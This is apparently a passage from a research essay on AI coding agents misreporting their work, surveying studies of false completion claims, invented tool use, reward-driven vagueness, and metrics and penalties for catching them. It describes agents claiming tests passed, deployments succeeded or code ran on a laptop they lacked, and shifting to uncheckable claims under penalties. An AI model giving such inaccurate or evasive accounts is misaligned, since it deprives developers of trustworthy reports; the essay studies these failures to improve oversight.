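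A log must cover every way an agent could have taken an action before a missing entry proves that the agent didn't take it. If the payment agent can't send messages, "I told the support team" is false. If it can send them through a system that the checker doesn't see, the developer has to fetch that system's records. The records must also match what the agent is claiming. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health result, though genuine, was for an older version.

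To check a claim about duplicate charges, the developer would have to wait for the data and give the new code to a random half of customers to rule out other causes. The data would show whether the prediction came true, but not whether the agent had good grounds for it. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, treats these questions separately. If the finished product fails on cases the agent never saw, that failure alone doesn't count against the agent's account of its own testing.

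General assurances are the easiest claims to check, because someone can run the test the agent didn't run. A checker can also compare what the agent tested with what it claimed, without running anything new.

### Claims that users challenged

Yang and colleagues did this by hand for several hundred claims. The conversations they used come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of sessions between coding agents and developers working in public GitHub repositories. The developers opted in by installing Entire.io, a tool that logs each session and links it to the resulting code.

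Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. From these they drew the 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, and they could establish what was wrong with 339 of them. Two of the researchers independently sorted those 339 into eleven subtypes. Their agreement averaged 0.757, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

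| Subtype | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Misreporting observations** | **45 (13.3%)** | |
| Wrong quantity | 11 | 14 pending to-do items, when there were ten |
| Wrong account of an action | 13 | A tooltip added to a button that never received one |
| Wrong result of a check | 21 | "All clean", from output cut down to one line |
| **Misattributing evidence** | **28 (8.3%)** | |
| Wrong source | 3 | Code that the user supplied, credited to the wrong component |
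| Wrong object | 13 | An edit to one page, credited to another |
| Wrong version | 12 | A fix "already on" a change that had merged an hour earlier |
| **Overstating task success** | **235 (69.3%)** | |
| Overstated completeness | 110 | "Done", after a push to the wrong repository |
| Overstated handling of conditions | 71 | A promise to show all findings, on a page that still requested 100 |
| Intermediate result as proof | 56 | "Should start normally", after a partial test |
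| **Faulty technical explanations** | **42 (12.4%)** | |
| Unsupported cause | 25 | One function blamed for silent audio |
| Incorrect rule | 17 | A program said to omit a message that it does print |

A claim can have more than one label, so the counts add up to more than 339.

Overstated success is by far the largest category, and it often accompanied real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. But it had then pushed the result to the main repository, and the user's pull request tracked a branch in a different copy of it.

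In the "should start normally" case, an agent based a general assurance on a narrow test. It had rebuilt a plugin for a coding tool called OpenCode and tested the plugin's startup in isolation, with a mock client in place of OpenCode's real services. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally and would not hang. The user tried it immediately, and it hung. Yang and colleagues accept that "should" left some doubt, but they judge that the closing assurance went beyond an exploratory suggestion. To report the result faithfully, the agent would have had to describe the test, including the mock client, and say that nobody had yet checked startup in OpenCode.

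These claims took time to sort out. After a challenged report, the median case took three more user turns and about 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity, and the averages were 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes. A model labelled 40% of user messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in other sessions. The software was often still broken, so the false report may explain only part of the difference.

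### Contradictions and support gaps

Yang and colleagues distinguish a claim that evidence contradicts from a claim with a *support gap*, which is broader or more certain than the records justify. The to-do count is a contradiction, because a directory listing showed ten items. The audio explanation has a support gap. The agent wrote that one function produced a silent stream, which could have been true, but its observations didn't rule out the rest of the audio code as the cause.

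A simple mismatch penalty would lower the agent's reward only for the to-do count. A stricter checker could also catch the audio claim, because the claim plainly goes beyond what the records show the agent had established.

The table leaves out 56 of the 395 challenged claims. Even a stricter checker couldn't have settled these, because the records didn't establish the state of the work. This can happen when the records lack code, images or information about the running program.

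Such claims probably make up a larger share of all misleading claims than of this collection. Yang and colleagues dropped claims whose source material was unavailable, and they could collect only problems that a user noticed. None of their eleven subtypes covers thinking or effort, but that doesn't mean agents rarely make claims about them. A user can check "should start normally" by starting the plugin, but can hardly dispute "I considered every edge case" unless one of the cases fails.

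The researchers also drew 500 other sessions at random, without relying on complaints, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of these reports (37.24%) and two or more in 100. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels. The 162 include reports whose only fault is a support gap, so a mismatch penalty would apply to fewer than 162.

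Yang and colleagues also built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that follows their categories. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. These scores exclude claims that the annotators could not resolve, so they don't measure how the detector would handle those. The detector was also sometimes too strict. It flagged a report that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

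*AgentSWE* uses a narrower standard and faults a report only when the records contradict it. In its tasks of building and optimizing agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the six contradicted reports on the building tasks, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its final program gave the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. So a claim to have tested code can be checked even when the records can't show whether the code works.

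### Actions on machines the model did not have

In April 2025, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. The model defended the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation it said that it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer.

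A checker that only searches a log for matching commands might mark the model's claim to have used a laptop as undetermined, because the log doesn't cover the laptop. With a list of the model's tools, the checker would mark the claim as contradicted, because the model had no laptop. A list of what the agent can do is sometimes enough to check this kind of claim.

Chowdhury suggested that o3's reinforcement learning might amplify a problem that ordinary training usually reduces. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested a similar idea on smaller models. They wrote questions that a model could answer only with a particular tool, such as the current time in a named village, for 296 different tools. They then withheld the tool and counted how often the model invented one, or, in a second test, misused an irrelevant tool or invented a better one. The table gives the results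 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model:

| Reinforcement learning | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Using tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reasoning first, then using tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training on mathematics problems that involved no tools also raised both failure rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step accounts for most of the increase. But the model that reasoned first also learned its training task much better, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of reasoning and of learning more. The researchers counted invented tools in answers to single questions, not false statements at the end of a long task.

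OpenAI's later figures suggest that developers can reduce this kind of behaviour. A monitor that read reasoning traces from conversations representative of real use flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning version of GPT-5. On a separate test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. These deception rates cover several kinds of deception, some minor, so they don't show how often either model invented an action.

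### Whether a penalty makes these claims more common

None of these studies penalized claims that the record contradicted and then counted claims about effort, reasons or effects. They show that agents make claims that the record can't confirm or refute, and that invented tools can become more common under a reward without that penalty. Unverified claims also rose in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, which had no checker. Whether penalizing contradicted claims would add to these increases is unknown.

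In the session data from Tang and colleagues, inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of all the episodes, and its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 while the overall rate of problems fell. This growth does not by itself show displacement, because a share can grow without any increase in misreporting. If an agent makes 100 mistakes in one month, including 20 false reports, and 50 in a later month, including 15, the share rises from 20% to 30% although there are fewer false reports.

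Command-line agents, which had a higher share of misreporting than agents inside code editors, also became more common in the later months. The share of misreporting rose within each group too, but neither rise was statistically significant. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and claims of completion over honest reporting, but they had no information about how any of these agents were trained.

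### Habit or response to reward

An agent may also claim effort out of habit, even if no grader has rewarded such claims. Language models first learn by predicting text, most of it written by people. In emails, cover letters and descriptions of code changes, people often write that they have "carefully reviewed" something, and often they have. A model can learn to put the phrase at the end of a piece of work without learning that it should depend on whether the review happened. Developers then train the model to imitate sample answers, and any samples with such phrases strengthen the habit.

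This explanation is based on how models learn, not on a measurement of where the phrase comes from. Yin and colleagues' results are consistent with it, since their model invented tools on 34.8% of the questions even before they trained it. But its makers had already trained it to follow instructions, so we can't tell from the starting rate whether the behaviour came from human text or from the instruction training. Starting rates also vary widely between models. On the same questions, Llama3.1-8B invented tools 62.5% of the time, and Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, did so 4.1% of the time.

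An experiment should be able to distinguish a habit from a response to reward. If an agent writes "I reviewed every edge case carefully" out of habit, the sentence should be about as common when the agent opened two files as when it opened 200, and about as common before training as after. If the agent has learned that graders give credit for the sentence, it should become more common during training, especially in runs that ended badly.

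A developer could isolate the effect of the penalty by training two copies of the same model with the same grader, adding a mismatch penalty for only one, and counting the claims of effort in both. If the copy with the penalty made more of these claims, and made them in runs where it would otherwise have written "All 40 tests pass", that would be displacement. If both copies made them equally often, the claims would be an existing habit that the penalty had not made worse.

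## Measuring vagueness, hedging and specificity

To run that experiment, a developer needs a way to count vague, hedged and uncheckable claims. Researchers have built several measures, mostly for text other than agents' reports. The five reports on the payment bug can be used to test them. Report A falsely claims that all 40 tests pass. Report B discloses the three failures and the untested staging system. Report C mentions only the edit, D says retry handling is more robust, and E claims a careful review and fewer duplicate charges. A useful measure should separate B from the other four.

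### Counting hedge words

The simplest measure is hedge density, the number of hedges in a text divided by its number of words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models explain moral judgments, includes a complete word list: forms of "seem" and "appear", then "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain". A program counts these words, except those with a negation, such as "not" or "never", in the three words before them.

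None of the five reports contains a word on this list, so all five have a density of 0. The list leaves out "should", probably because it usually expresses a duty in a moral judgment. If a developer adds it, D has one hedge in seven words, a density of 14.3%, and the others stay at 0.

An honest agent can easily score higher than that. "The fix may fail on staging, which I could not test" has two listed words out of 11, or 18.2%. "Could" isn't a hedge here, since the agent is stating what it was unable to do, but the program counts it because "not" comes after it. The program would also count "appears" in "The error appears in the log."

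Hedge density therefore rises when an agent admits real doubt, so training that makes an agent more candid could raise it. It can also fall without any improvement if a model replaces the listed words with other vague ones.

### Detecting hedges from the whole sentence

A trained detector learns from sentences that people have labelled as certain or uncertain, so it can use context that a word list ignores. Much of the early work used scientific papers. According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), hedging words are fairly precise signs of uncertainty, but how well they can be detected depends heavily on the field. A detector trained on biology papers may recognize "these results suggest" and miss "we should be good to go".

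Newer methods use a language model to detect hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives a model one sentence at a time and asks for every hedge phrase, without topic-specific words, so that the phrase could express doubt about any subject. This catches phrases like "I doubt that" and "highly likely" without a fixed list.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) measures how confident a sentence sounds. Several models score it from 0 to 100 based only on its wording, and the method averages their scores to reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. The models also receive example phrases with the confidence levels people associate with them.

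Such a score would probably place report D near the middle and the other four near the top. E sounds as sure as B, so measuring tone doesn't help identify confident claims that nobody can check.

A detector also can't establish whether a hedge is justified. *Saying More Than They Know* notes that existing work doesn't separate performed hesitancy from real doubt. For an agent's report, the record can supply part of the answer. A developer could take every hedged claim and ask whether the logs settle it:

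strategic hedging rate = hedged claims that the logs settle ÷ all hedged claims

Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 hedged claims before training, and the logs settle 20 of them. After training, the reports contain 150, and the logs settle 70. The share that the logs settle has risen from 20% to 47%, and all 50 added hedges are on claims the agent could have stated definitely. If the logs had settled only 30 of the 150, the share would still be 20%, and most of the added hedges would reflect gaps in the evidence.

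This rate needs a comparison with the same model on the same tasks, because models use hedges inconsistently. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews the evidence. Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models favor decisiveness over expressing uncertainty and so hedge little. Eikema and colleagues (2025) found considerable inconsistencies in the hedging words models choose, so "probably" may mean different things in two models' reports. Harsha and colleagues (2023) found that models stated an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were. The subject matters too, as Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

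### Scoring how specific a sentence is

Vague claims often contain no hedge, so other researchers have tried to measure specificity directly. Speciteller, a tool that Junyi Jessy Li and Ani Nenkova published in 2015, estimates the probability that a sentence is specific rather than general. It combines two classifiers, one based on word meanings and the other on surface features such as sentence length and counts of numbers and capital letters.

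The number feature favours A and B, since B contains three numbers, A contains one, and C, D and E contain none. But length favours E, which has 13 words to B's ten. Both features would also count against "staging untested", one of the most useful phrases in any of the reports, because it has only two words and no number.

Any score like this has two weaknesses. A false claim can be as specific as a true one, so A does well. And an agent can add exact figures that don't matter. Consider this variant of C:

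- **C+:** "I changed 14 lines in two files and ran 40 tests."

Every part of it is true and exact, and it contains as many numbers as B. A developer who reads it learns nothing about the three failures and may well assume the tests passed.

### Unspecific commitments in climate reports

Companies have long had reasons to write vaguely, and Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) measured the result in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk*. They trained classifiers on paragraphs from companies' reports. One classifier identifies paragraphs that contain a climate commitment or action, and another judges whether a paragraph is specific. Their index is then

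cheap talk = unspecific commitment paragraphs ÷ all commitment paragraphs

A plan to cut a named factory's emissions by 30% by a stated year would lower the index, and a promise to pursue a greener future would raise it. Emissions also tended to grow faster at companies with more cheap talk. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that unspecific wording can be a sign of poor performance.

The idea transfers easily to agents if success claims replace commitments. D and E would then score 100%, because they consist entirely of unspecific success claims. A would score 0%, the best possible value, because its false claim is specific. The index also ignores omissions, so C+ would score as well as A. A developer would also need new training examples, since a classifier trained on corporate prose about emissions can't be expected to recognize vague claims about software.

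### The share of claims that can be checked

Methods for scoring the facts in long answers split the text into claims before checking them, which makes it possible to count the claims that can't be checked. *VERISCORE* (2024) criticizes an earlier method, FActScore, for extracting every claim whether or not anyone could verify it. It criticizes another, SAFE, for doing the same and then filtering the claims for relevance, which is slow and sometimes removes verifiable ones. At the time, SAFE's instructions for revising and filtering claims cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, not counting the claims themselves, or about $1,700 for 10,000 reports with ten claims each.

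VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, searches for evidence with a search engine and checks whether it supports each claim. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs the method with GPT-5 and describes the scoring. If A is the set of extracted claims and S is the number that the evidence supports, precision is P = S/|A|. Recall is R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the number of correct claims expected from a good answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

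Web search can't verify an agent's claim that 37 tests passed, so claims like this need a different source of evidence. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor to VeriScore, describes VeriScore's verifiable claims as ones that can be checked against reliable external sources such as Wikipedia. Under that definition, an extractor might discard "All 40 tests pass" before anyone checked it. The results below assume that the developer has replaced the search engine with the agent's logs and set K to 3, the number of claims in B.

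| Report | Verifiable claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| C+ | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The score does well on the original five because recall halves C's score. It fails on C+, which gets the same score as B, because K is a number of claims and doesn't reflect which facts the reader needs.

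VeriScore would hide a shift towards vagueness over the course of training because it discards unverifiable claims. A report with three supported claims gets the same score whether it contains no vague claims or ten. FActScore extracts every claim, which is an advantage for measuring this shift, as long as the program labels the unverifiable claims and keeps them in the count.

The other feature is the choice of K, which researchers usually set to the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers in a domain. If training cut the supported claims in every report from six to three and the developer then recalculated the median, K would also fall to three and recall would stay at 1. The developer should therefore fix K before training starts.

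### Asking a model judge

A model judge with written instructions can check for faults that no formula captures. The most detailed published instructions are for the judge that Liang and colleagues used to detect their four kinds of bullshit. Weasel words include qualifiers such as "some" or "might", passive constructions, and unnamed authorities such as "experts believe". Paltering covers statements that are "technically true but intentionally omit key context or details". They measure the share of answers in which the judge finds each fault.

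With these instructions, a judge would probably flag D for weasel words or empty rhetoric and E for unverified claims. C and C+ are paltering, but the judge needs the test log to detect that. Even with the log, the word "intentionally" requires the judge to decide whether the agent meant to mislead, which the log rarely shows. A developer who adapts the instructions for agents should drop that word.

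Ten people judged each of 30 answers, and they agreed little on any of the four faults, including weasel words. In the first two columns of figures below, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Fault | Agreement among people | Agreement of judge with majority | Answers on which judge matched majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 0.41 | 70.0% |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 0.39 | 70.0% |
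| Unverified claim | 0.18 | 0.80 | 90.0% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 0.21 | 83.3% |

The judge matched the majority on every answer where at least eight of the ten people agreed, so it seems reliable on clear cases. But displacement is likely to show up first in unclear cases. With only 30 answers, a match rate of 70% is consistent with a true rate between about 54% and 86%.

The judge agreed with the majority much better on unverified claims than on weasel words. Whether a claim has evidence behind it is a narrower question than whether its wording is evasive. The two researchers who sorted users' challenged claims for Yang and colleagues also agreed well when they had a record to compare each claim with. A developer will probably get more consistent results by asking several narrow questions ("Does this claim name a quantity?") than by asking whether a report is vague.

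### Four measures to read together

A low hedge density, a high specificity score and a perfect VeriScore are all compatible with a report that hides three failed tests. But an agent would find it hard to mislead readers without affecting at least one of four numbers, provided the developer calculates all of them on the same reports:

- **Contradicted share** = contradicted claims ÷ (contradicted + supported claims)
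- **Undetermined share** = undetermined claims ÷ all claims
- **Disclosure** = known failures that the report mentions ÷ known failures
- **Specificity** = particulars named ÷ all claims

A mismatch penalty pushes down the contradicted share. The undetermined share is 100% minus verification coverage, so it rises when agents shift to claims the checker can't verify. A simple specificity score gives a claim one point for each of four things it names: a particular object, a quantity, a condition and a result. "All 40 tests pass" earns three points, because it names the tests, their number and the result, but not the conditions under which they ran. "I reviewed every edge case carefully" earns none, because it doesn't name any particular case.

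| Report | Contradicted share | Undetermined share | Disclosure | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.7 |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| C+ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| D | – | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| E | – | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |

Disclosure separates the reports most clearly here, because only B scores above zero on it. But measuring it requires a list of failures, which nobody has for many tasks. The other three measures require only the report and the logs. Specificity alone would rank A above B, so a developer should never read it without the contradicted share.

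Reports D and E have no contradicted share because they contain no checkable claims. If the developer calculated the share for each report and then averaged, these reports would be left out, and the average would cover a smaller and more specific set of reports after training than before. Adding up the claims from all reports first avoids this problem, both for the contradicted share and for the other claim-based measures.

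How the program splits claims also affects the results. "All 40 tests pass" can count as one claim or 40, and counting it as 40 would lower the measured share of undetermined claims in any report that also contains vague ones. The developer should use the same extraction program, with the same instructions, on reports from before and after training.

### Building the list of known failures

For software, a program can take the failures from the last test run, while for other work the developer can plant defects. Smyth and colleagues checked each planted defect in three ways before running any agents. They confirmed that a model shown only the relevant files reported the defect, that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it from the files, and that every one of those files was needed to spot it. Without such checks, an agent could lose credit for missing a defect that nobody could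 have found.

An agent can't disclose a failure it never encountered. Smyth and colleagues counted a defect as read only if every line needed to identify it had appeared in the agent's tool output. A developer measuring the share of failures that an agent discloses could apply the same rule, counting only failures that the agent's tool output had shown in full. Otherwise, the share could fall because the agent had become less thorough rather than less candid.

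The developer should also use the same tasks throughout. An agent that improves during training will fix the easy failures and leave the obscure ones, which may be harder to describe. If disclosure stayed at 40% as the set of failures shrank, the agent might still have become more candid about the hard ones. Planting failures that the agent can't fix, such as a test that depends on a missing service, keeps the set constant.

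### A worked case

Suppose an agent writes ten claims per report. Before training with a mismatch penalty, the checker can settle six of them, of which 1.5 are false on average. After training, the checker can settle four, of which 0.2 are false on average. The table compares this result with a possible honest improvement from the same starting point. All the figures, including those for disclosure and specificity, are invented.

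| | Before training | After training, with displacement | After training, with honest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per report | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claims the checker can settle | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| False claims among those | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Contradicted share | 25% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Undetermined share | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Disclosure | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Specificity | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

A developer who tracked only the contradicted share would see it fall from 25% to 5% and call the training a success. Real improvement produces a similar share, 3.3%. The two cases differ in the other three rows. In the displacement column, uncheckable claims rise from four to six, the reports include fewer specifics, and the agent discloses no more of its failures than before. Readers also get less true information, because supported claims fall from 4.5 to 3.8 per report.

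These numbers still don't prove that the agent misleads readers as often as before. The checker now finds 1.3 fewer false claims per report, and each report contains two more uncheckable claims. If the original four uncheckable claims are no more misleading than before, 1.3 of the two new ones, or 65%, would have to be misleading for the total to stay the same. If only 30% are, the reader gets 0.7 fewer misleading claims per report, and the penalty has helped despite the shift.

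To find out, the developer has to examine a sample of undetermined claims using evidence that the checker didn't have, for instance by running the test that the agent skipped or looking up the message it claimed to have sent. If 25% of the undetermined claims were misleading before training, each report would have contained, on average, one misleading claim among its four undetermined ones and 1.5 among the rest, for a total of 2.5. The total would still be 2.5 after training if 2.3 of the six undetermined claims, or 38%, were misleading. With a sample of 200 claims from before training and 200 from after, each from a different report, the developer would detect a rise from 25% to 38% about four times out of five.

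No amount of evidence will settle some claims, such as those about how carefully the agent thought. The developer should still report these, as a separate count, because they are the claims an agent can most easily use to avoid scrutiny.

### What developers publish

AI companies test their own models for some kinds of misreporting and describe the results in system cards. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company looks for in coding work. Both terms refer to claims that someone could disprove by checking a record.

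Newer OpenAI documents have separate tests for deceiving users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool", and OpenAI also uses simulated coding traffic to forecast misaligned behaviour. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models, pairs the search test with one called "Blocker Deception". Tests like these could cover omission, since an agent that says nothing about a broken tool also deceives its user. No heading in the Astra card's alignment chapter refers to vagueness.

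Anthropic has measured omission at least once. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) quotes the company as reporting "large reductions in the rate of important omissions" compared with two earlier models, and more moderate gains in factual accuracy. Honest improvement would reduce both omissions and factual errors, and accuracy figures alone could not show that.

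Anthropic's definition of honesty also covers vagueness. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an honest model should not create a false impression through omissions or technically true statements, or avoid commitment by giving vague answers or hedging heavily. Anthropic assesses these qualities when it evaluates how well the model follows its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The specific tests named in the summary cover other things, such as invented facts, false premises in questions and giving in to pressure.

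Combining all of these qualities into one honesty score could hide displacement, because a model that told fewer lies but gave more evasive answers might score the same as before or better. Anthropic may also have changed its tests since then, as its *Announcements* page lists newer models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

The measures named above include no rate of undetermined claims and no specificity score, so outsiders can't use them to tell whether a fall in false completion claims came with a rise in uncheckable claims. A developer could show this by publishing the four measures for the same model and tasks before and after training with a penalty. Most of the data already exists, since a checker that marks claims as contradicted must also have identified the ones it couldn't settle.

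## Penalizing claims that cannot be checked, and what it costs honest uncertainty

A developer who already counts undetermined claims can also deduct reward for them. Vague and unverifiable claims would then cost an agent something, but so would honest guesses. One more report on the payment bug shows the problem:

- **B+:** "37 of 40 pass, three retry tests fail, staging untested. The failures are probably a timeout, which I have not confirmed."

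A developer could use that guess, and the agent labels it honestly. But the checker can't confirm or rule out a timeout from the logs, so it gives the guess the same verdict as D's "should now be more robust".

### Ways to charge for an uncheckable claim

The simplest rule subtracts a fixed amount for every claim. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers as lists of claims, each with a stated confidence. Each claim scores 1 if the checker judges it correct and 0 if not, minus 0.6 either way. A correct claim therefore scores 0.4 and an incorrect one −0.6, so making a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be judged correct. When the researchers raised the deduction to 1.0, so that even a correct claim scored 0, the model left out more facts.

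Liu and Wang penalized uncheckable claims more harshly. A model judge rated how objective and independently verifiable an answer's claims were, and an answer that scored too low received −1 in total, whatever else it contained. Verifiability improved, but the researchers measured it with the same model that had been the judge in training, so the gain may be overstated.

A developer could instead penalize the agent only when it could have found evidence and didn't look. *VeriCUA* (2026) uses a similar reward for a model that judges whether other agents completed their tasks. The judge can give a verdict immediately or first probe for more evidence. It is penalized more for a wrong verdict if it never probed, and rewarded more for a correct one if it didn't need to. Applied to reports, this rule would penalize "the fix should work" if the agent could have run the tests in a minute, but not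 a forecast about customers, for which no evidence existed yet.

Another option is to allow some uncheckable claims without penalty, as *ClaimDiff-RL* does for hedges in captions. A rule could also require the agent to attach evidence to each claim or mark it as unchecked. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyze data, comes close to requiring evidence. Its judge receives a summary of the evidence from the agent's run, so the score depends on what the agent observed rather than on the judge's own beliefs. *Veri-R1* has a counterpart to marking claims as unchecked. A model that labels a claim as supported or refuted gets full credit for the label only if it finds all the relevant evidence, but the label "not enough information" is exempt from this condition.

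An experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov suggests that demanding evidence can work well. In their logic setting, either answer can be proven when it is correct, and models rewarded only for proven answers stayed 90–99.5% honest throughout training. But those models had to give one of the two answers, whereas an agent writing a report can say nothing.

### Misreporting moves a second time

Suppose the mismatch penalty L is 1.5, as in the earlier example, and the developer also subtracts 0.6 from the score of any report with an uncheckable claim. Reply E's score falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and reply D's falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Reply C mentions the edit but leaves out the failures. Because it contains no uncheckable claims, it keeps its score of 0.6 and becomes the highest-scoring reply.

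The table compares this penalty with the alternatives, assuming that the grader gives B+ the same credit as B and that marking a claim as unchecked halves the credit for D and E.

| Rule | A | B | B+ | C | D | E | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | E |
| Charge for any uncheckable claim | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | C |
| Charge only if evidence was within reach | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | E |
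| First uncheckable claim free | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | D |
| Attach evidence or mark as unchecked | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.4 | C |

Penalizing uncheckable claims only when the agent could have obtained evidence spares E, because nothing the agent could have run would have measured its care or the effect on customers. B+ is still penalized, since the agent could have rerun the three tests with a longer time limit. The allowance protects B+, but it also protects D, which has only one uncheckable claim.

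B is never the best reply, however large the charge, because C incurs no charge and stays 0.3 ahead of B. Any charge above 0.2 moves the agent from E to C. The charge still helps, since above 0.5 it puts both D and E below B, and a developer who reads C at least gets no false assurance. But the user still doesn't hear about the three failures.

Penalizing the share of uncheckable claims instead of their number would be a mistake, because an agent can lower the share by adding irrelevant true claims. Both of E's two claims are uncheckable, so its share is 100%. If the agent adds eight true statements about which files it edited, the share drops to 20%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found this kind of padding in models trained on a reward based on the numbers of supported and total claims. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. For every method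 that gave long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained such claims.

### How many honest hedges the charge hits

With the simplest penalty, B+ scores −0.3, less than the 0.1 that A scores for its false claim of success. To avoid this, a developer could use a detector to tell strategic hedges from honest ones and penalize only the strategic ones.

Let s be the share of hedges that are strategic, t the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of honest hedges that it flags by mistake. For each strategic hedge that loses reward, the number of honest hedges that also lose it is

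(1 − s)f ÷ (s × t)

Take 1,000 hedges, of which 200 are strategic, and a detector that flags 90% of strategic hedges and 10% of honest ones. It flags 180 strategic hedges and 80 honest ones, or 0.44 honest hedges for each strategic one. The table gives the same ratio for other cases:

| Detector | 50% of hedges strategic | 20% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (every hedge pays) | 1 | 4 | 19 | 99 |
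| Flags 80% of strategic, 20% of honest | 0.25 | 1 | 4.8 | 25 |
| Flags 90% of strategic, 10% of honest | 0.11 | 0.44 | 2.1 | 11 |
| Flags 95% of strategic, 2% of honest | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

As training reduces strategic hedging, a larger share of the hedges the detector flags are honest. If strategic hedges fall from 20% of all hedges to 1%, the 90% detector goes from flagging mostly strategic hedges to flagging 11 honest ones for each strategic one. A developer who sets the penalty at the start of training would have to review it as the mix of hedges changes.

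Model judges may have high false-alarm rates even when they have good evidence. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) asked models to decide from a verified record whether a source of reward signals was honest. Three large models reliably lowered their estimate of its honesty when a check failed, but did not reliably raise it when a check passed. Their verdicts on honest sources also depended on irrelevant details, such as which letter stood for "honest". The models had to answer in a single step, and they might clear honest sources more often if they could reason first.

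The ratio measures how many honest hedges lose reward, but what the model learns depends on the average loss per hedge. With the 90% detector and a penalty of 0.6, a strategic hedge loses 0.54 on average and an honest one 0.06, so the pressure against strategic hedging is nine times as strong. But graders who like good news may give no extra credit for "probably a timeout", and then even a loss of 0.06 would make B+ worse than B. The agent could then learn not to report its suspicions.

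### Why models guess

Declining to make a claim is another honest response to doubt, and most tests of language models discourage it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this to grading. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance, and on average it scores better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed grade this way, including SWE-bench, which runs a project's tests on an AI-written code change. A peer-reviewed version of the argument appeared in 2026.

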